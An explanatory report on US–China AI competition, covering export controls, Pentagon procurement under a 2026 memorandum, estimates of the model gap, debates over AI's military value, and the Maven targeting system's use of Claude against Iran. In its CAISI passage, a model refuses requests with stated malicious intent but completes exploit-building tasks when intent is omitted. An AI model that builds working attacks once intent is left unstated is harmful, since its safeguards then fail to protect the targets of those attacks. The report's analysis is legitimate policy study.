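# AI Export Controls and Military AI Procurement under US–China Rivalry

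## Why the United States and China treat advanced AI as a security matter

Officials in both Washington and Beijing regard the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models as a source of military as well as commercial power. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump described the American aim as "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The US government tries to turn American strength in AI into an advantage over China mainly through export controls and military procurement. Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to certain countries or users. Procurement is the government's own buying, which determines whose AI the armed forces and intelligence agencies use, and on what terms.

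### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can draft a contract, write software, summarise reports or search a program for security flaws. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, computer code and other data, which takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Training produces a set of numbers called parameters, or "weights". Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can run on their own machines and nobody can recall.

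Three American companies compete at the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts this short list with China, where dozens of companies build competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain model families, and so do the phone maker Xiaomi and Meituan, a food-delivery company. Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, having trained it entirely on Chinese chips, and by the end of that month it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. (Popularity there reflects price as well as ability.)

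Gul argues that China can remain competitive even if one or two of its AI companies falter. But the United States has three frontier developers, so if the government falls out with one, it loses access to a third of its best domestic suppliers.

None of these companies is an arms maker. Governments paid for the first nuclear weapons and navigation satellites and controlled them from the start, but frontier AI developed in the civilian market, largely because the same model can serve a hospital, a bank and an army. Civilian customers and investors therefore cover the cost of training it, while an arms maker would have to spend the same amount again to serve one buyer. Z.ai, for example, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and at about $65 billion by July.

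Armed forces are thus in the odd position of catching up with the public. In the June memorandum Trump ordered agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly, so as to close the gap between what ordinary users can get and what national security staff have. The month before, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War.)

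### Dual use, the security dilemma and deterrence

A technology is dual-use if it serves both civilian and military ends. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software so that the bank can repair them can also find those flaws for an attacker. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), encountered this problem when it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, where no such purpose was stated. A defender might ask for the same work to check whether a flaw is dangerous. Chips are also dual-use, since the hardware that trains a shopping assistant can also train software for selecting military targets.

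Dual use worsens the security dilemma, in which one side's defensive step looks like a threat to the other. A country that builds missile defences to protect its cities also weakens its neighbour's ability to retaliate, so the neighbour builds more missiles. John Herz named the dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worse when attack has the advantage over defence and when outsiders cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. AI meets the second condition. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is used to plan supply convoys or cyberattacks.

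The June memorandum is an example of the dilemma. Trump justified faster adoption partly by saying that competitors were already deploying AI for military and intelligence purposes. A planner in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, could likewise see the American goal of "decisive" advantage as a reason for China to adopt AI faster.

Whether the rivalry is a security dilemma is open to dispute. In a security dilemma, both governments mainly want to be safe, so restraint and reassurance can reduce tensions. If one of them instead wants to change the existing order by force, for instance over Taiwan, restraint by the other gives it time, and the case for strict controls is much stronger.

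Deterrence means preventing an action by convincing an opponent that it would fail or would cost too much. Glenn Snyder separated the two forms around 1960:

- Deterrence by denial works through the prospect of failure: an island with enough anti-ship missiles can persuade a hostile navy that its landing force would never reach the beach.
- Deterrence by punishment works through the prospect of pain: a nuclear power warns that it will answer an attack by destroying the attacker's cities.

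AI could serve deterrence by denial or by punishment. Better cyber defences would be a form of denial, and a threat to retaliate against a rival's data centres would be a form of punishment. Restricting a rival's access to chips differs from both because it aims to limit what the rival can do, whether or not it is deterred.

### The government's two levers

The first policy tool is export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Chips are the easiest thing to control because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Cloud services are harder to control because a Chinese company can rent chips in another country's data centre and use them over a network (remote access) without any chip crossing the Chinese border.

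Models are even harder to withhold. The owner of a closed model can refuse Chinese customers, but the model's outputs can still reach China. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities, does not require access to the weights. Trump's memorandum gave officials 120 days to set up partnerships with willing companies against "malicious distillation attacks", among other threats. Developers cannot withhold an open-weight model once they have published it.

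The second lever is the choice of whom the state buys from. Here the government needs no licence system, because it acts as a customer. It can favour some companies, refuse others and write conditions into contracts. The White House used all of these in the June memorandum:

- Agencies must review their purchasing so that they can quickly take on the most advanced models from several vendors.
- Contracts or other means must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.
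- Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and this extends to work done as a subcontractor. They may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to two of the president's senior assistants.

The US government also uses its buying power to influence the content of AI models. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order that, according to the White House, bars the federal government from using models with "ideological biases or social agendas".

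The United States uses export controls to slow China down, and their success depends on what Chinese companies can build, rent or smuggle. It uses procurement to speed up its own forces' adoption of AI. This most immediately affects American companies, which may have their own views about what the military should do with their products.

### Policy from 2017 to 2026

Five dates mark the main steps.

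- July 2017: China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with the goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- October 2022: BIS imposed licence requirements on exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips.
- October 2024: President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, which told agencies to adopt AI for national security within a set of governance rules, and which Trump rescinded in June 2026.
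- July 2025: The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, whose 103 recommendations rest, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), on the premise that the country is racing its rivals for "global dominance" in AI.
- September 2026: AI companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments whose title uses the administration's new name for all AI.

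US policy changed direction most clearly when the White House replaced Biden's memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed of adoption. The White House's explanation supports that reading. It said the older memorandum burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left forces dependent on single vendors. The Pentagon had already moved in the same direction with its January 2026 AI strategy.

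The new memorandum prioritizes speed, but it still requires testing and holds commanders responsible for lawful use. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons. Much of the memorandum's practical effect will depend on that directive and on a classified annex.

### How far apart the two countries' models are

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are probably six to nine months behind the best American ones. The lower figure comes from CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, the latest broad official comparison, so the year-end estimate involves some extrapolation.

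CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and a range of American models the same tests in software engineering, cyber tasks, science and mathematics. It combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. On the resulting scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91 percent of the time. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which puts it six months behind.

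Other estimates are similar. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks in five fields. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 through the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also compared open-weight and closed models regardless of country and found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of only four months since January 2026. Because Chinese companies are major developers of open-weight models, this may indicate a narrower national gap, but it does not measure that gap.

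Some estimates of the gap are far smaller. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index found the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model just 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at around 3 percent. These figures are differences in score, and a small difference in score can correspond to a long lag in time. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, about 5 percent below GPT-5.2's score of 152.0 that month. But OpenAI's small model o4-mini had scored 144.9 in April 2025, more than seven months before DeepSeek's release.

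The choice of test matters even more. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and three American models, in percent, run from a dead heat to a rout:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
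| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building attacks from known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Every model scores near the ceiling on the mathematics test, so it no longer distinguishes between them. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, which makes it hard for any developer to train for. The cyber row also shows that a lag of only a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026, four months earlier, but American cyber ability rose so fast in those months that Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

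The strongest challenge to the six-month figure came from Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that the six-to-12-month lead American policymakers relied on might have collapsed. Kimi K3 had placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's text ranking, which is based on users' votes for the better of two answers. It also cost 40 percent less than Opus 4.8.

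A week later, the British and American testing institutes published a narrower and less flattering result. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, it did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20.

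Users' votes are a reasonable guide to which assistant people like. The attack tests are more relevant to military power, although they cover only one field and the simulated network had no defenders. Kimi K3 may well have brought the overall lag below six months for a time. By late November, opinion had shifted back towards a longer lag. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

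## The argument that advanced AI gives military advantage

A lead of six to nine months in AI models matters to a defence planner only if it produces better-armed or better-led forces. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026), a six-page memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, is the fullest official statement that such a lead can do this. Hegseth called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force, meaning units should redesign their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines.

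### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Hegseth listed the American strengths that the strategy should exploit: computing power, inventive companies, deep capital markets, and two decades of combat data that no other military can replicate. Seven "pace-setting projects" are supposed to turn these strengths into military capability. Each project has a single leader, who must show progress every month.

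| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, help to manage battles |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better simulations of combat against opponents who use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
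| Project Grant | Intelligence | Moving deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Leading AI models for three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | AI agents for office work |

(The description of Project Grant is too vague to show what anyone will build.)

Hegseth set short deadlines for almost everything. Each service, command and agency had 30 days to name at least three projects to follow the first seven. Any office that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs much of the programme, has a week to justify the refusal. Hiring plans were due in 60 days and first demonstrations of the seven projects in six months. The most demanding target is to have the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, which Hegseth made a "primary procurement criterion". A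 Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute.

The early results are mixed. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, reported that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the demonstrations and had not commented on the projects' status by mid-August. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reported that AI use in the department had grown almost nineteenfold, but that adoption was still under 50 percent in June.

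The passage on "Responsible AI" is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity. He also ruled out models whose makers' usage policies might limit lawful military applications. Officials had 180 days to write an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the Pentagon use a model for every purpose the law permits, with no further limits set by the vendor. On the reading of Defense One (2026), a use of AI then has to meet only the legal standard that governs military force in general, and no special higher one. (Anthropic's insistence on keeping two limits of its own led to its break with the Pentagon in February.)

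Hegseth also told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what its makers and users intend. The memorandum contains no evidence for this comparison, which depends on how much advantage AI brings and how quickly a slower country would be harmed by lacking it.

### Six premises

Hegseth's memorandum consists mostly of orders and leaves much of the reasoning implicit. Officials, analysts and AI company leaders have supplied the rest in pieces, and together the pieces make this argument:

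1. AI speeds up decisions. A commander with better AI gains decision advantage, the ability to understand a situation and act on it faster or better than an opponent.
2. AI multiplies cheap autonomous systems, because each drone needs less of a skilled pilot's time.
3. AI finds and exploits flaws in software, including the software that runs an enemy's networks and weapons.
4. AI accelerates weapons research.
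5. A lead in models therefore becomes a lead in military force.
6. The lead may compound, since better AI helps to build still better AI, and a short lead could become a lasting one.

Combat and testing provide evidence for the premises about decisions, drones and software flaws, while the premises about weapons research and compounding rest mainly on forecasts. There is a good deal of historical evidence, much of it discouraging, about the step from better models to stronger forces. Most sceptics focus on that step, and one can accept every listed claim about what AI can do and still doubt that the country with the best models will have the strongest forces.

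### Faster decisions

American headquarters still use a staff system from Napoleon's time, according to *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The paper argues that AI can cut the time for a decision from days to minutes by combining intelligence reports, refining threat assessments and recommending actions.

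Command centres have already adopted some AI. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, describe Combined Joint All Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon programme that helps headquarters process large amounts of operational data. The programme produced a first usable version in 18 months and reached commands around the world six months later. Plumb and Horowitz are both former Pentagon officials, and Plumb ran the office that led the work. American operations in 2026 tested speed on a much larger scale.

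Faster decisions can still be bad ones. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries operated largely automatically, and Kane and Chaudhry recount that the operators had learned to trust the system and had no way to question it when its assumptions were wrong. Language models make this problem worse in one respect, because they produce fluent and precise recommendations whether or not they are right.

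An opponent can also attack the information that fast decisions depend on. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding under cardboard boxes and disguising themselves as trees, and inflatable decoys and fake bunkers have been used in the war in Ukraine (Steckler, 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, advises US forces to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which commanders set the aim and subordinates work out how to achieve it. If this advice is right, building a single headquarters to see everything and decide instantly would be a mistake.

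### Cheap autonomous weapons

Horowitz's work on adoption makes him a leading sceptic about decisive AI advantage, but he is also a leading advocate of the premise about drones. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he describes an era of "precise mass", in which AI, commercial manufacturing and old, widely available guidance technology let almost any country strike accurately in large numbers.

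In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi of The Economist told Schneider that average pilots of small strike drones in Ukraine hit their targets perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the time, and elite pilots up to 75 percent. Jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact. When AI guides the last few hundred metres, the hit rate exceeds 80 percent after about half an hour of training. Steckler cites a similar rise, from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent with AI-assisted navigation, although the strikes were still not very precise. One Ukrainian company sells its guidance module for $300.

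RAND's researchers explain why numbers matter so much. As ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* recounts, they applied a mathematical model from the First World War to a fight between a few excellent drones and 950 cheap ones, and the cheap ones won. The model is probably Frederick Lanchester's square law, which applies when every unit can attack any unit on the other side:

fighting strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

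Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its size, because a larger force both shoots more and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A side with three times as many drones therefore wins unless each enemy drone is more than nine times as effective. The number of pilots used to limit how many drones a force could fly, and the researchers are interested in what happens when AI removes that limit.

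None of this makes a lead in frontier models decisive. A $300 module can run a small vision program, but Steckler reports that models capable of reasoning take far too long to decide on the hardware a drone can carry. Even the best object-detection programs perform about 30 percent worse on such hardware than in the laboratory. Every drone in the war still needs at least one human pilot, and often a crew. If numbers decide the outcome, factories matter more than models, and the United States could not mass-produce autonomous drones without Chinese components, because substitutes do not yet exist. Scharre (2026), another long-standing analyst of military AI, argues that drones and AI are making the United States and its adversaries more evenly matched.

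### Software flaws and weapons research

AI could relieve the shortage of skilled people in cyber operations. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, considers this shortage the main reason cyberattacks have mostly brought tactical gains and seldom changed the course of a conflict. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted in the NonZero Newsletter, concluded that "the consequences of losing the AI arms race are no longer theoretical".

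Cyber operations are tied much more closely to frontier models than drones are, as the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 in building attacks suggests. Horowitz warned Schneider against imagining "magic cyber weapons" that open any network on command. He pointed out that important networks are already under constant attack and that Stuxnet, the sabotage program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, was very hard to make. But he said this before Mythos Preview existed, and his caution, which is based on the scarcity of experts, carries less weight if models can do more of the experts' work.

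The claim about weapons research is much less well supported. Its supporters reason that if a model can do the work of thousands of scientists, some of the results will have military uses. Horowitz, who takes the possibility seriously, gives the examples of materials that make aircraft harder to see on radar, batteries that make laser weapons practical, and sensors that find submarines. Such sensors would matter most, because submarines carry the nuclear missiles that are hardest to destroy in a surprise attack. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) discusses research that uses generative AI to search for high-temperature superconductors, which could make networks of submarine detectors practical. Nobody had confirmed a breakthrough by February 2026.

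AI systems can contribute to research, but evidence is lacking that they speed up the steps from a discovery to a tested weapon in large-scale production. Those steps require physical trials and factories, so faster laboratory work does not shorten them. Hegseth's goal of turning intelligence into weapons "in hours" may be realistic for a software update or a new jamming technique, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a submarine detector.

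### From better models to stronger forces

Horowitz's 2010 theory of adoption capacity uses a new military technology's financial cost and the organisational change it requires to predict how fast it will spread. Civilian companies bear most of AI's cost, so money is a much weaker barrier to its spread than organisational change. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which made many different weapons possible, and suggested that commercial development could spread military uses quickly and leave the pioneer with little advantage. He later added in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that using AI well could require organisational change from established militaries.

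Railways are a good precedent for military AI. Every major power had railways and telegraph lines by the late nineteenth century, but Clark, Patt and Crone observe that only Prussia built the organisation to exploit them in war, so its armies gathered faster than its opponents could react. They expect AI to follow this pattern, since rivals can buy much of the same technology.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, reaches a similar conclusion from economic history. He considers AI a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its main benefits only after other things have changed around it. Electricity, for example, saved factory owners little energy when they simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own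 motor.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, looked for the same delay in armed forces. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, largely because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Russia had pioneered some electrical weapons, including mines, but had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical companies. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had 25 telephones. The Germans listened to Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

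Russia's failure with electricity might only reflect that it was poorer than Britain, so Ding and Dafoe also compared the two countries' submarines, a narrow technology that needs only a small group of specialists. Russia came much closer to keeping up with submarines, which suggests that its thin civilian base in electricity was a large part of the problem. They infer that AI's main military effects might not arrive until about the 2050s, and that countries with many people and companies able to work with AI will benefit most.

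This only partly weakens the case for American advantage. Horowitz thinks that rapid spread may erase a leader's advantage, while Ding and Dafoe argue that countries with a weak civilian base may never catch up. But China has a strong base in AI, with dozens of competitive developers. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding advises preparing for a "diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to a single breakthrough.

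In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the general case that organisations set the pace of AI adoption, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They distinguish inventing a method from building products on it and from adopting those products. The technology publisher O'Reilly has noted how close the essay is to Ding's thinking. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and dynamics of its own. Although armies seem to fit their description, the essay is therefore weaker support for the military sceptics than it first appears.

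Much in the Pentagon's record supports the sceptics. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, notes that the Army took from 2013 to 2025 to develop and settle on a new fitness test. He identifies eight kinds of barrier to military AI, including technical problems, culture, industry and oversight, and expects them to slow autonomous weapons more than software.

One reply is that the electricity comparison rests on a single case, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, and that their forecast predates the current generation of chatbots. AI also reaches users over existing networks, with no factory to rebuild. The command programme that Plumb and Horowitz describe took two years to go worldwide, which is slow for software but very fast compared with the Navy's adoption of radio. War can also overcome resistance. Steckler thinks a total war with China would lower most barriers, but he doubts it would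 leave time to build the factories and retrain the forces.

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, accepts most of what the sceptics say but uses it to support Hegseth's conclusion. He argues that since rivals soon learn how to build comparable models, the advantage will go to whoever fields them fastest. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) likewise interprets the January strategy as an attempt to win a race to adopt AI. On this view, the strategy is an attempt to solve a problem that Horowitz and Ding correctly identified.

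Fielding AI models quickly may not give a military an advantage if the models are poorly tested. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office roughly in half. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators bypass systems they do not trust, so a model that reaches them in 30 days without proper tests may go unused. Jackson's RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) argues more broadly that a country accumulates the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents and misuse, so good risk management can be a competitive strength.

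### An illustration: the fielded lead

Slow adoption can cancel a country's lead in AI models. The adoption delay is the time between a model's release and its routine use by the armed forces.

fielded lead = model lead + (rival's adoption delay − own adoption delay)

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States leads China by 7 months in AI models, and that US forces take 18 months to adopt a model while China's take 12. An American company releases a model in month 0, and US forces use it from month 18. A Chinese company matches the model in month 7, and the PLA uses it from month 19. The US lead in fielded models is 7 + (12 − 18) = 1 month.

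The 7 months lies within current estimates of the gap. The 18 months is the upper end of what Kane and Chaudhry report for a single security authorisation, the process of certifying that a system is safe to put on a government network. The 12 months for China is an assumption. Small changes in these inputs alter the result a great deal:

| Model lead (months) | US delay | Chinese delay | Fielded lead |
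|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 18 | 12 | −3 (China fields first) |
| 7 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| 7 | 1 | 12 | 18 |

The last row shows what would happen if the Pentagon met Hegseth's 30-day target and China did not speed up. Cutting a month from the American delay has the same effect as adding a month to the model lead, so the Pentagon could gain more by speeding up its own approvals than the Commerce Department could by slowing Chinese developers. The formula measures only time, not how well soldiers use a model or how much difference the model makes. It also assumes a single delay for each military, while a real force would have a far longer delay for weapons than for office software.

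### Whether a lead compounds

If AI systems can eventually help to make smarter systems, even a one-month lead might grow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this argument in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He wrote that if China could not obtain millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might for a time be the only ones with the most powerful models, and might turn that temporary lead into a durable one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, comparing a lead of a year or two in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's superiority over Iraq in 1991.

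Such forecasts usually involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. In the interview *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding describes a common belief in US security circles that the first country to reach AGI will gain a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. Horowitz doubts that AGI will arrive at a single moment. He told Schneider that abilities may keep growing, and that American companies could make the breakthroughs while China's government adopts the results faster. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) accepts that AGI would bring military advantages but thinks the benefit of being first is easy to overstate.

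The record so far does not settle whether the American lead compounds. If it does, the Chinese lag should lengthen, and the estimates show no clear increase since 2023. But the gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. If models improve twice as fast, a six-month lag means twice the gap in ability. Ideas also spread to rivals. Dotterrer contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where the physics has been in textbooks for decades but only nine countries have built a bomb, because governments can deny their rivals the materials. AI's main methods are also public, but its materials are commercial goods. He puts the lag of open-weight models at just three months.

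The political scientist James Fearon argues that even a very large lead in AGI would not give a country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or a perfect defence against them. His argument appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND published with the University of Pennsylvania. No country could rehearse either the strike or the defence under real conditions, and its rival could use decoys, random movements, isolated computer networks and other means of delivery. Even a country with overwhelming conventional superiority could not safely invade a nuclear-armed opponent. However, much of what American and Chinese planners prepare for falls short of invading each other. A lead in AI could matter a great deal in a conventional war over Taiwan, even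 if it did not make either country's nuclear weapons useless.

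## Frontier models in US military operations in 2026

The claim that AI speeds up military decisions had its first large combat test in early 2026. American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a January raid and went to war with Iran on February 28. According to press reports, they used Anthropic's model Claude in both operations. During the Iran war, officers accessed Claude through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform.

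### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a company that specialises in combining data from many sources, took over. The Maven Smart System is the project's main product. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents, describes a process that runs roughly like this:

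1. Data arrive from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted communications and intelligence databases. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, put a yellow box around each possible target.
3. An analyst checks the labels.
4. A language model answers questions in ordinary English, looks for patterns across thousands of detections and helps to develop possible courses of action.
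5. A separate algorithm ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target, using time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. An officer picks an option and orders the strike.
7. Sensors record the result, and officers can use the damage reports to produce a new target list within minutes.

Claude entered this process through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, the software that connects language models to Maven. Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks, where no other frontier developer had yet put a model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later acknowledged that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Any language model used in Maven in the first days of the Iran war was therefore very probably Claude.

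Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls Claude an add-on to Maven, because Maven could already combine data and assess bomb damage before language models existed. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder, summarising the Washington Post, however, describes a system that suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. These accounts are compatible if databases and computer vision supply candidate targets and Claude helps officers search and sort them.

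Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, but Maven shortens several stages of the targeting process. In the older procedure described by Defense One, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets along with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners write the war plan, and operations staff turn it into orders. With Maven, the stage after approval can take almost no time. Palantir representatives told Janes in May 2026 that parts of the software can connect sensor to weapon automatically once a person approves a target. In trials, a soldier did this on a phone or tablet.

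Maven has spread quickly. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Defense One, September 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, as saying that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. All the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world, use it for intelligence and operations, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, supply chains and budgets. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, but it extrapolated this figure from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

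### What is established about Venezuela and Iran

Very little is public about AI in the Venezuelan raid. Start Magazine cites Axios for the report that the military used Claude in the operation, and CSIS adds only that it ran through an unspecified Palantir system. No published account establishes what it did there. It could have helped to track Maduro's movements, or it could have summarised documents for planners. (Anthropic's reported query about the raid later became part of its dispute with the Pentagon.)

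The use of AI against Iran is much better documented, and officials have confirmed some of it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video on March 11 that AI tools turned work that took hours or days into seconds. He added that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, he did not identify any systems. A few days earlier, his spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, had described a modest role for AI in a report carried by Jewish World Review. He said AI did the first screening of incoming data, while analysts did the verification and higher-level analysis.

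Officials were more open about Maven than about Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Stanley told a Palantir conference on March 12 that the platform also identifies the unit best placed to strike and generates a plan of attack for it. The public evidence of Claude's part in the war comes mainly from journalists' unnamed sources, as does the most far-reaching claim, that AI evaluated whether strikes were legal. The Brennan Center repeats that claim with the word "reportedly".

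Central Command and the White House published running totals of targets struck, all of them minimums:

| Period from February 28 | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| To March 5 | 2,000 | about 330 |
| To March 11 | 5,500 | about 460 |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | about 340 |

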